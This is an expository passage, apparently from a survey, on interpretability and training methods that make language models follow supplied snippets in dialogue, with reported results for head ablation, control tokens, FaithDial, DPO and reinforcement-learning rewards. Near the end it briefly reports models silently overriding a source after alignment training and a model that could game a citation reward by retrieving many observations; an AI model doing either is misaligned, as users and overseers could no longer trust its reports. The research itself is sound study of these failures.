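Changing the snippet can show which source a model followed, but not how the model produced its answer internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for the components that push an answer towards the supplied text or towards memory. They weaken or strengthen those components and check whether the answer changes. If this worked reliably, developers could make a model more faithful without retraining it.

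A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the stream:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the heads added and $m^l$ is what the feed-forward layer added. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can apply the same conversion to one component's contribution to estimate how much it adds to a particular word's score. This method, the logit lens, is less reliable in early layers.

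### Copying against recall

Suppose again that the altered snippet dates the first Tour de France to 1911. On the competition account, some heads copy "1911" from the snippet and raise its score, while other components raise the score of the remembered "1903". The model outputs the date with the higher total score.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeated the sentence up to the false word. GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Attention heads influenced the outcome more than feed-forward layers did. Two heads strongly favoured the true answer, which they did by attending to "Google" and lowering its score rather than by raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share of true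 answers from 4% to 50%. A model can therefore give the remembered answer because it copies less from the prompt, even if its recall is no stronger.

Earlier research located stored facts mainly in feed-forward layers. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain how a question reaches a stored fact. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced a possible route in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Early feed-forward layers seem to add associated facts to the vector for a country's name. Later attention heads then pass either the remembered capital or the one stated in the prompt to the final token. Removing late feed-forward layers had little or no effect on the answer.

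### Reversing one head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, changed a single head in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 384 heads:

1. They wrote 62,992 prompts, each of which gave a country the wrong capital and then asked for its capital.
2. They took 100 prompts that the model had answered with the supplied city and 100 that it had answered from memory.
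3. For each head, they used the logit lens to compare its contribution to the two cities' scores.
4. They multiplied the output of the most influential heads by various factors and kept the factor that worked best on those 200 prompts. For head 7 in layer 15, which favoured remembered capitals, this was −0.7.
5. They applied that change to all 62,992 prompts.

The share of answers with the supplied city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the remembered one fell from 43% to 4%. Part of the gain came from answers that had originally named neither city. The factor of −0.7 reversed the head's contribution instead of just removing it, as a factor of 0 would have, so the head made the answers it normally promotes less likely. The result shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it alone normally determines it.

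Other changes had smaller effects. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%, and strengthening a head that favoured the supplied city raised the share of supplied answers by 12 points.

The reversed head mostly promoted geographical words. Yu and colleagues made the same change on CounterFact, a dataset that also covers subjects such as products and their makers. Both supplied and remembered answers became rarer, and invalid answers became more common. The head seems to specialise in geography rather than in memory as a whole.

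### Removing heads from eight models

Jin and colleagues looked for heads whose removal would have a more general effect. Their method, path patching, isolates one head at a time:

1. They ran the model on a prompt with a false capital and recorded every head's output.
2. They replaced the false capital with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded the outputs again.
3. They reran the original prompt with every head fixed at its original output, except for one head that received its output from the placeholder run. The change in the two capitals' scores measured that head's importance.
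4. They ranked the heads and set to zero the outputs of those that most hindered use of the supplied capital. A separate set of examples determined how many to remove.

Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, the average share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. Attention heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for questions about languages, countries and continents. With passages retrieved for 1,000 Google searches, recall of the correct answer improved by 6.2% on average.

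Jin and colleagues also tried instructing the models to use the supplied text. This table shows the percentage of answers that gave the false capital, which the prompt stated either in one sentence or in a longer document.

| Model | False capital in | Unchanged | Instructed | Heads removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Sentence | 40.8 | 87.5 | 68.9 | 95.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Document | 52.8 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 94.4 |
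| GPT-J | Sentence | 62.5 | 64.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-J | Document | 56.9 | 76.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Sentence | 53.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Document | 4.0 | 2.2 | 73.4 | 85.3 |

When the snippet was a single sentence, an instruction worked better than removing heads in GPT-2 XL and almost as well in LLaMA2-7B. Removing heads helped most where the instruction failed, as in LLaMA2-7B when the snippet was a document. Jin and colleagues did not test how removing heads affected the models' other abilities, but they acknowledge that those heads may have other functions, such as relating distant parts of a text.

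### What later studies confirmed and revised

Later work supports the general picture, but not the idea that a few attention heads have fixed roles. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that heads were far less specialised, and changing the most influential ones raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The logit lens may have missed the important heads, or the mechanism may be spread over many heads.

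They also found that the prompt had exaggerated the effect of copying. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time, up from 5%. Rewording the prompt improved accuracy about as much as changing the heads did.

The choice of subjects was also a problem. Over half of the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, where a product's name often includes its maker, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could copy the "remembered" answer from the prompt. In most other categories, the false answer still dominated after the change to the heads.

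A head's role can also depend on how long the supplied text is. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports the effects of removing individual heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model. Removing one head raised the probability of the supplied answer by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph supported the claim. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

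The effects of removing several heads are not additive. In one attempt to restore remembered answers, removing the best single head raised their average probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, probably because changes in early layers alter what later heads receive.

The paper's remedy, JuICE, selects heads that help with every type of conflict. It records these heads' outputs in one run of the model, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run. JuICE outperformed the earlier head-removal method in most tests, but the second run adds computation.

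Some attention heads seem to be useful across subjects. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched for ways to make models less easily distracted by their input and found both shared and subject-specific components. In its main model, an intervention found by searching across several kinds of fact preserved normal answers better than one designed for a single kind.

The evidence is more consistent on when the remembered and supplied answers separate. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 31 models, the two separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. However, training after pretraining had no consistent effect on how often models gave the remembered answer, which became 12.7 points less common in the Qwen3 models and 20.9 points more common in the Ministral-3 Instruct models. A map of attention heads made on a base model may therefore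 not apply to the chat model built from it.

### Whole responses in ReDeEP

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied longer text. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked hallucinations in answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of structured data. For each token that Llama-2-7B-chat generated, they calculated two kinds of score:

- For each head, the context score takes the 10% of source tokens that received the most attention, averages their final vectors and measures how similar the result is to the new token's vector.
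- For each feed-forward layer, the parametric score measures how much that layer changed the predicted probabilities of the next token.

Hallucinated responses had lower context scores in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher parametric scores in the later layers. The heads whose scores best tracked hallucination tended to be copying heads. They had usually attended to the right part of the source, but the information was lost later in generation, so a model can be unfaithful to its snippet even when it attends to it.

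The scores are only rough measures of where content comes from. A feed-forward layer's change to the next word can reflect grammar or style as well as fact. The figure of 1,006 heads is also less striking than it seems, because every head's context score uses the same vector for the new token. If a response is generally close in meaning to its source, nearly all the scores will be high.

Sun and colleagues also found that disrupting the copying heads or amplifying the late feed-forward layers reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that the components matter for producing supported text, but not that they cause most hallucinations in normal use.

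ReDeEP detected hallucinations slightly better than other methods. On RAGTruth, its best version for Llama-2-7B scored a hallucinated response higher than a truthful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Sun and colleagues then used the scores during generation, strengthening copying heads and weakening late feed-forward layers whenever a token's score indicated a risk of hallucination. GPT-4o judged the resulting text more truthful overall.

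Later studies of hallucination detection partly agree. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) found that the attention heads most useful for detecting hallucinations were often among the 25 heads that copy most strongly in a model. But *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) found that its detection signal was spread across many heads, mostly in the middle layers.

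### Learning how much memory to use

Instead of choosing components in advance, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, train a small control for every feed-forward layer. For each token, it multiplies the layer's output by

$$\alpha = 2\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector entering the layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier $\alpha$ therefore ranges from 0 to 2. It starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and can then move down to reduce the layer's contribution or up to increase it. The original weights stay fixed.

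Li and colleagues train the controls by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each question, and training favours those that match the reference answer and follow the required format. The paper calls the reward for matching the reference answer "faithfulness", although this reward does not compare the answer with the supplied text.

The table shows average F1 against the reference answer on six question-answering datasets with supplied passages.

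| Model | Unchanged | Standard fine-tuning | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.02 | 65.53 | 66.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.08 | 75.23 | 75.94 |

The gain is large for the small model and under one point for the larger one. Not all of the small model's gain comes from better use of the passages. On the three datasets where Li and colleagues tested SPARK with parts removed, the full method raised the small model's average from 59.9 to 69.1. Training with the format reward alone reached 65.2, so more than half of the improvement didn't require rewarding correct answers. Using a fixed multiplier for each layer reached only 60.2, which suggests that the multiplier needs to be adjusted for each token.

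SPARK lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 points for fine-tuning all the weights. On a separate set of conflict questions, it raised the 8B model's exact-match rate from 27.2% to 28.6% for simple questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% for questions that required several steps.

SPARK's multipliers moved furthest from 1 in the later layers, which fits ReDeEP but seems at odds with Jin and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward layers hardly mattered in GPT-2 XL. The models and tasks differed, and reducing a layer's output over a whole answer differs from removing it before one word. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that, in models that read images, attention favoured what the image showed while feed-forward layers reinforced prior knowledge, which supports a role for both components.

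### Whether the account applies to dialogue

No well-known study has tested these interventions on Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial or similar dialogue datasets. ReDeEP comes closest because it scores whole responses, but those responses don't come from conversations.

Most of the experiments compare two candidate words at one position. This comparison could work for the date in a reply about the Tour de France, but not for "I love watching it", which is neither a fact from the snippet nor a competing fact from memory. A model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia may have learned to imitate such remarks, so weakening its recall of facts might not stop it from making them.

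In a conversation, a model can copy from the user's messages as well as the snippet. If the user says 1903 and the snippet says 1911, strengthening a copying head could favour either date. Jin and colleagues tested a simple version of this conflict by giving GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about a capital. The model gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Memory may therefore influence which text a model copies, so more copying doesn't necessarily mean more use of the snippet. ReDeEP's intervention has this weakness because it strengthens a head's entire output, including anything copied from the user. Ortu and colleagues change attention to one chosen word, which could more easily target the snippet alone.

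Even then, a reply might be faithful without being useful. The models that Ghaddar and colleagues trained on FaithDial already recited irrelevant facts, and stronger copying could make this worse. To test this properly, researchers would need to change facts in FaithDial snippets, strengthen the model's attention only to the snippet, and have people separately rate factual claims, personal remarks and relevance to the user's last turn.

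## Training experiments that raise the use of supplied facts

Likelihood training teaches models to imitate human replies, which often included information that wasn't in the supplied snippets. Researchers have tried to correct this by labelling the human replies by faithfulness, having workers rewrite them, penalising unfaithful replies, and rewarding models for following the supplied text. Most of these methods reduce hallucination, but several also make models recite the snippet instead of answering the user.

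### Control tokens

Rashkin and colleagues kept all 73,571 wizard replies in their training data but labelled each one, so that a model could learn to tell faithful replies from small talk. The labels are control tokens, extra symbols at the start of the model's input. A program derives them from the gold response:

- The voice token records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun, such as "I" or "my". Of the training replies, 44% did.
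- The precision token records whether the reply falls in the low, middle or high third of the training data for lexical precision.
- The entailment token records whether a classifier predicts that the snippet entails the reply. It did so for 23% of the training replies.

The training objective is still cross-entropy, but the model now also conditions on the control tokens. During training, the tokens describe the wizard's actual reply, so the model can learn that a reply labelled "high precision" mostly reuses the snippet's words. When the model is in use, there is no wizard's reply to label, so Rashkin and colleagues set the tokens to "no first person", "high precision" and "entailed" on every turn. The model then writes the kind of reply that followed those tokens in training.

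The table gives results for T5 on test conversations about topics that also occurred in training. The last four rows are human ratings from 1 to 5.

| Measure | T5 | T5 with control tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without first person (%) | 51.1 | 99.7 |
| Lexical precision (%) | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Lexical recall (%) | 51.9 | 62.1 |
| Predicted entailed (%) | 45.1 | 89.0 |
| Faithfulness | 3.66 | 4.64 |
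| Objectivity | 2.82 | 4.53 |
| Relevance | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| Fluency | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The automatic scores improved partly because the tokens use the same measures, so the human ratings are better evidence. The fall in relevance is small but statistically significant. Recall rose along with precision, so the model didn't become more faithful by saying less.

The tokens' effects overlap. On the development set, the voice token alone raised the share of replies predicted to be entailed from 44.4% to 65.1%, the entailment token alone raised it to 80.0%, and all three tokens together raised it to 89.4%. Discouraging personal talk therefore produced a good part of the gain, which fits the finding that disclosure is the most common kind of hallucination in this dataset.

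It's less clear that the tokens are necessary. In an appendix, Rashkin and colleagues report training T5 without control tokens on only the 12,000 or so replies that met all three conditions. The classifier labelled 91.9% of this model's replies as entailed, and their lexical precision was 85.6%, both slightly better than with control tokens. Selecting about a sixth of the data thus worked as well as labelling all of it on automatic measures, though people didn't rate this model. The tokens do add flexibility, since the same model can still produce chattier replies if the settings change.

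### More faithful but less cooperative

The audit by Dziri and colleagues also covered a GPT-2 model with control tokens. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the linguists found hallucinations in 36.0% of this model's replies, compared with 81.2% for plain GPT-2. But they labelled 42.0% of the control-token model's replies uncooperative, compared with 3.6% for plain GPT-2. Most of the uncooperative replies copied much or all of the snippet without adapting it to the conversation.

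Hallucination fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose only from 11.7% to 19.5%. The share of uncooperative replies rose by about 38 points.

An example from Rashkin and colleagues shows how this happens. A user who has just learned that the chemist Ernest Beaux developed the perfume Chanel No. 5 asks when he made it. The snippet mentions the liberated spirit of the 1920s. Plain T5 answered that he was making it in the 1920s. T5 with control tokens repeated the whole sentence about Coco Chanel's reasons for launching a scent, so the user had to find the decade in it.

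An average relevance of 4.66 out of 5 seems inconsistent with 42.0% uncooperative replies, but the two figures are hard to compare because people rated replies from T5 and the linguists labelled replies from GPT-2. The two groups also judged different things. Rashkin and colleagues asked whether a reply was a natural response to the previous turn, and a recited fact on the right topic may meet that standard more easily than it satisfies Grice's maxims.

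Control tokens also changed the kind of hallucination. Plain GPT-2's hallucinations were mostly invented opinions and experiences, while the controlled model's were mostly unsupported factual claims. That may be worse for users, because a wrong date is harder to discount than a chatbot's claim to love surfing.

On the other two datasets, control tokens reduced hallucination only to about the human level. The rate was 67.0% on CMU-DoG and 65.2% on TopicalChat, compared with 66.5% and 63.9% for people. This may be because the precision groups are relative, so if most replies in a dataset barely use the document, the top third can still contain many unsupported ones.

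### Rewriting the training replies

Filtering out bad replies breaks up conversations and discards most of the data. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues had crowdworkers repair the replies instead. They left out Wizard of Wikipedia conversations in which the wizard had no snippet, and focused on those the apprentice had started. They used 44% of these from the training set and all of them from the validation and test sets.

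Ten workers, who had passed a 20-question test and a pilot round, labelled each wizard reply using the audit's categories and then edited it if necessary. They replaced unsupported content with a paraphrase of the snippet, added facts to generic replies, and connected uncooperative replies to what the user had said. If an edit made the user's next turn incoherent, the worker rewrote that turn as well.

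The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard replies and 28.1% of the user turns. Three new workers then checked 500 edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful, compared with 20.9% of the original wizard replies.

Training T5 on FaithDial's repaired data instead of Wizard of Wikipedia cut its human-rated hallucination rate from 55.8% to 23.2%, although FaithDial is only about a third of the size. These figures come from FaithDial's test conversations, which could favour the model trained on similar ones. But the rate also fell by about half on the original Wizard of Wikipedia test set, from 48.0% to 24.2%.

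The benefit also extended to TopicalChat, a dataset the FaithDial model was not trained on. The FaithDial model hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat. However, it scored lower on cooperativeness (3.07 out of 4, against 3.53) and engagingness (2.20, against 2.56).

On FaithDial's own test set, cooperativeness ratings rose from 2.97 to 3.63 and engagingness ratings from 1.72 to 2.33. However, raters scored these qualities only for replies they had already judged faithful, so the averages cover less than half of one model's replies and more than three quarters of the other's. The ratings also come from conversations where paraphrasing the snippet is usually enough. Ghaddar and colleagues found with CHARP that models trained on FaithDial often restate irrelevant material when the snippet contains a distracting fact.

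Adding control tokens to the old data lowered T5's hallucination rate to 44.2%, while training on the repaired data, FaithDial, without the tokens lowered it to 23.2%. Adding the tokens to FaithDial lowered the rate to 20.8%, but with 200 replies per model that difference could easily be chance, and cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55.

### Loss truncation and contrastive training

Loss truncation, which drops the training examples with the highest loss, reduced T5's hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia from 55.8% to 42.5%, about as much as control tokens did. It also kept cooperativeness at 2.87, whereas control tokens lowered it to 1.97. The method had seemed a poor fit for this dataset because most of its replies contain hallucinations. On FaithDial, loss truncation made no clear difference (24.2% against 23.2%), as expected with few bad replies left to drop.

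FaithDial also made a contrastive objective possible, because it often provides a faithful and an unfaithful reply to much the same turn. Dziri and colleagues added a loss called InfoNCE to the usual training. The model represents the history and snippet as one vector and each candidate reply as another. The product of the two vectors gives the reply a score $s$, which is high when they point in similar directions. With $s_0$ for the faithful reply and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ for up to eight hallucinated ones, the loss is

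$$-\log\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}$$

If all nine replies match the context equally well, the loss is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If the faithful reply scores 3 higher than each of the others, the loss drops to about 0.34. To reduce the loss, the model therefore has to represent faithful replies as a better match for their context than hallucinated ones. Cross-entropy does not directly require this.

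Some of the hallucinated replies, or negatives, are original wizard replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. For the rest, Dziri and colleagues replaced verbs or names in the snippet and gave the altered snippet to a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. If the snippet dated the Tour de France to 1903, a negative might be a fluent reply with another year. Such negatives are useful because they resemble the correct reply in style and topic, so the model can't reject them just for sounding chatty.

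T5 with InfoNCE had the lowest hallucination rate in the human evaluation, 19.9%. Its lead over plain T5 on FaithDial was only about seven replies in 200, which may be chance. The stronger result is that it paraphrased more, scoring 2.92 out of 4 for abstractiveness against plain T5's 2.43, without becoming less faithful or less cooperative.

Dziri and colleagues also tested 200 questions that the snippet could not answer. Annotators judged 83.2% of the InfoNCE model's replies appropriate, compared with 33.3% for a T5 with loss truncation. But the InfoNCE model was trained on FaithDial and the T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia, so the models differed in both data and objective. The data probably matters more, because FaithDial contains many examples of how to handle such questions. When asked whether it had considered being a paramedic, the Wizard of Wikipedia model said it was a nurse. The FaithDial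 model said it was a bot and couldn't be a paramedic, then explained what paramedics do.

### Subtracting hallucination from the weights

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, train a model to hallucinate and then subtract what it learned. The method has four steps:

1. Train a dialogue model on the full dataset. Call its weights $\theta_0$.
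2. Continue training a copy on hallucinated replies only. This is the "anti-expert", with weights $\theta_{AE}$. For Wizard of Wikipedia, the replies come from FaithDial's annotations. For datasets without such labels, pairing each reply with a random snippet worked about as well.
3. Calculate the difference $\tau = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$, which represents what the model changed in order to hallucinate.
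4. Combine $\theta_0$ and $\tau$ so that the model moves away from the anti-expert.

The simplest combination, called task arithmetic, is $\theta_0 - \lambda\tau$, with one number $\lambda$ for the whole model. It treats every weight as equally responsible for hallucination. Elastic weight removal estimates each weight's importance from the diagonal of the Fisher information:

$$f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\left(\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\right)^2$$

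This value is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions on the data $\mathcal{D}$. Daheim and colleagues calculate it once for ordinary dialogue ($f_0$) and once for hallucinated replies ($f_\tau$), then set each weight to

$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0\,\theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_\tau\,\tau}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_\tau}$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the dialogue model and 0.54 in the anti-expert, so $\tau$ is 0.04. If ordinary dialogue accounts for nine tenths of the weight's importance, the new weight is 0.446, close to the original. If hallucination accounts for nine tenths, the new weight is 0.014, so the weight is almost removed. Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ would give 0.46 in both cases.

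Three specialists rated 218 replies per system, all from versions of Flan-T5, an instruction-trained T5. They scored a reply as attributable only if a source in the context supported all of it. The scale for cooperativeness ran from 1 to 3. These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia:

| System | Attributable (%) | Cooperativeness | Paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3 | 1.74 | 19 |
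| Control tokens | 85.5 | 1.58 | 12 |
| Control tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8 | 1.58 | 16 |
| Control tokens and elastic weight removal | 96.8 | 1.50 | 8 |
| Quark | 93.1 | 1.51 | 5 |
| Elastic weight removal with an abstractive expert | 75.1 | 1.62 | 25 |

(The paper gives paraphrasing as an average on a scale where 1 means copied and 2 means paraphrased, so an average of 1.08 corresponds to 8%.)

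With elastic weight removal added to control tokens, almost all replies were attributable to the snippet, but only about one in twelve paraphrased it. Quark, an earlier method, repeatedly samples the model's own replies, labels them with control tokens and trains the model on them again. Its attribution was nearly as high, but it copied from the snippet more than any other method tested.

To counteract copying, Daheim and colleagues trained an "abstractive expert" on replies that use many of the snippet's words but few long passages from it, then added what it learned to the main model. The combined model paraphrased more than plain Flan-T5 and was about as attributable (75.1% against 72.3%, not a statistically significant difference). So the method can make a model more faithful or make it paraphrase more, but it hasn't yet produced a large gain in both.

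Its main practical advantage is that the final model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed, whereas some competing methods run three models to produce each reply.

### Preference pairs

Like contrastive training and weight subtraction, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses examples of what a model shouldn't say. It trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to knowledge conflicts in *Context-DPO*, using questions with deliberately false passages.

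In one example, the passages make the footballer Bobby Moore a US citizen and Željko Komšić the US president. The question asks who leads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The preferred answer reasons through the passages and ends with Komšić. The rejected answer, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", relies on real facts and ends with Charles III. For a question $x$, let $g(y)$ measure how much more probable an answer $y$ has become since training began:

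$$g(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ comes from the model in training and $p_{\text{old}}$ from a frozen copy made beforehand. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+) - g(y^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the faithful answer gains on the stubborn one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model must stay near its starting point.

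The table shows how often models gave the passage's false answer to single-step questions. The prompt combines an instruction with wording that presents the passage as someone's opinion. Fine-tuning means ordinary likelihood training on only the preferred answers.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Prompt (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Context-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
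| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

When tested without a passage, the trained models did about as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They seem to have kept their knowledge and learned to set it aside when a passage contradicts it. But every passage in the training pairs was false, and the preferred answer always followed it. The training therefore rewarded following false passages, which Wu and colleagues warn about in ClashEval, where models already trusted false documents too readily.

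*RAC* (2026) also uses preference training, in this case to teach a conversational search assistant to ask clarifying questions that its retrieved passages support. It first fine-tunes a model on half of the data, then applies DPO to pairs of faithful and unfaithful questions. It generates the unfaithful questions by mixing the fine-tuned model with one that doesn't see the passages. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mixture, from 0, where the questions come from the fine-tuned model, to 1, where they are ungrounded. Values in between produce questions that read well but drift from the passages, which gives DPO plausible negatives without human annotation. The same approach could work for ordinary replies in knowledge-grounded dialogue.

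### Rewards for following the text

Preference training needs pairs of answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward determines which become more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same input and compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

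Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this in a method called CANOE. They took facts from Wikidata, an open database, and had GPT-4o write passages and questions based on them, producing 10,000 examples with short answers. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, some are mixed with unrelated passages, and some contain false facts that the model being trained has to follow.

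Their first attempt rewarded only correct short answers, and the models learned to copy phrases from the passage even when the task called for full sentences. With this reward, the quality of Llama-3-8B's longer texts, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 64.3 to 23.5. CANOE therefore asks for reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one, and adds up three rewards:

- The accuracy reward is 1 if the short answer matches the correct one.
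- The proxy reward is 1 if the model can reach the correct short answer when it reads the long answer in place of the passage.
- The format reward is 1 if the output has the required parts in the required layout.

With all three, the quality score rose to 79.7. The next table compares CANOE with a Context-DPO model that Si and colleagues trained. All scores are for Llama-3-8B. In the last three rows, a response counts as faithful only if the detector MiniCheck finds support for every statement in it.

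| Test | Unchanged | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with false passages (ConFiQA) | 58.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Multiple choice with false passages (FaithEval) | 52.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| Summarisation (XSum) | 64.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| Simplification (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

Context-DPO improved results on the kind of question used in its training, hardly affected longer texts and did worse on multiple choice. CANOE improved results on every task, though less on longer texts than on short answers. Its headline gain of 22.6 points is somewhat inflated because it relies on exact matches. On one set of questions with true passages, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of responses containing the right answer rose from 59.3% to 84.9%. Much of the increase in exact matches came from learning to answer in a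 few words.

The same experiments cast doubt on Bi and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning can't teach this skill. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on CANOE's examples raised its ConFiQA score from 58.2 to 70.3, nearly as much as Context-DPO did.

CANOE's training data has no multi-turn conversations. Its proxy reward checks that the long answer contains the needed fact but not that the rest of the answer is supported, which would matter in dialogue. Suppose the snippet gives only the date of the first Tour de France, and the long answer says that the race took place in 1903 and that Maurice Garin won it. The long answer still earns the full reward, because a model reading it can answer "1903".

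Later work addresses related weaknesses in rewards. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards individual reasoning steps, because rewarding only the final answer also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and penalises sound reasoning that goes wrong only at the end. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), on medical questions, rewards claims supported by retrieved evidence. It also limits retrieval, because a model could otherwise cite many observations for each claim until one happened to fit.

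General post-training may work against faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training gives models a tendency to override a source without saying so. To find the stage of training where this tendency arises, the paper has the final model write faithful and unfaithful summaries, then measures how strongly each earlier version of the model favours them. Because the summaries stay the same, any shift in preference must come from a particular stage of training.

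### Training models to cite the snippet

A reply that names its source is easier to check, and Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, reports that training models to cite can eliminate hallucination. The system, XKD-Dial, answers in English or Hindi from numbered passages and is supposed to put the passage number beside each claim. Its data combines Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial and DSTC9, with machine translations for the Hindi half. Training has four stages:

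1. The model learns to translate between English and Hindi.
2. It trains on English conversations whose replies contain citations.
3. It trains on a mixture of English and Hindi conversations with citations, weighted 40% to 60%.
4. It goes through 500 steps of GRPO with four candidate replies per prompt.

The reward in the last stage is a weighted sum of factual consistency as judged by an entailment model (weight 5), shared names (3), attribution (1.5) and fluency (1), with a slight penalty for length. A correct citation adds 5 and a wrong one subtracts 5. The largest weight is a "hallucination penalty" of 10 for citing a passage number that doesn't exist.

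This stage had almost no effect, changing the main scores by at most 0.008 across six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters. Pandya suggests that the citation rewards were already close to their maximum, which would leave little difference between the four candidates.

The claim about hallucination rests on the second stage, after which the automatic hallucination rate of several models fell to 0.0%. These are the English results for three of them, with factual consistency and citation F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

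| Model | Stage | Hallucination rate (%) | Factual consistency | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | Before training | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.960 |
| | After stage 2 | 0.0 | 0.121 | 0.980 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Before training | 16.0 | 0.153 | 0.693 |
| | After stage 1 | 81.0 | 0.227 | 0.287 |
| | After stage 2 | 0.0 | 0.288 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Before training | 4.2 | 0.124 | 0.912 |
| | After stage 3 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.980 |

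Flan-T5-Base's hallucination rate was only 0.5% before any training, so it had little room to improve. Its factual consistency score stayed near 0.1 throughout, and Mistral's score fell even though its hallucination rate improved. Entailment models are often too strict with dialogue, so a low consistency score doesn't prove that the replies were unfaithful. But the two measures can hardly both be accurate about how often the passages supported the replies.

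LLaMA-3.2-1B reached zero in English without citing anything, so citations can't explain its result. Pandya attributes the result to the model avoiding specific claims, but the sample replies contradict this. One describes a song as a double A-side single that spent two weeks at number one. Another confirms a reservation and gives a different reference number from the one in the expected reply.

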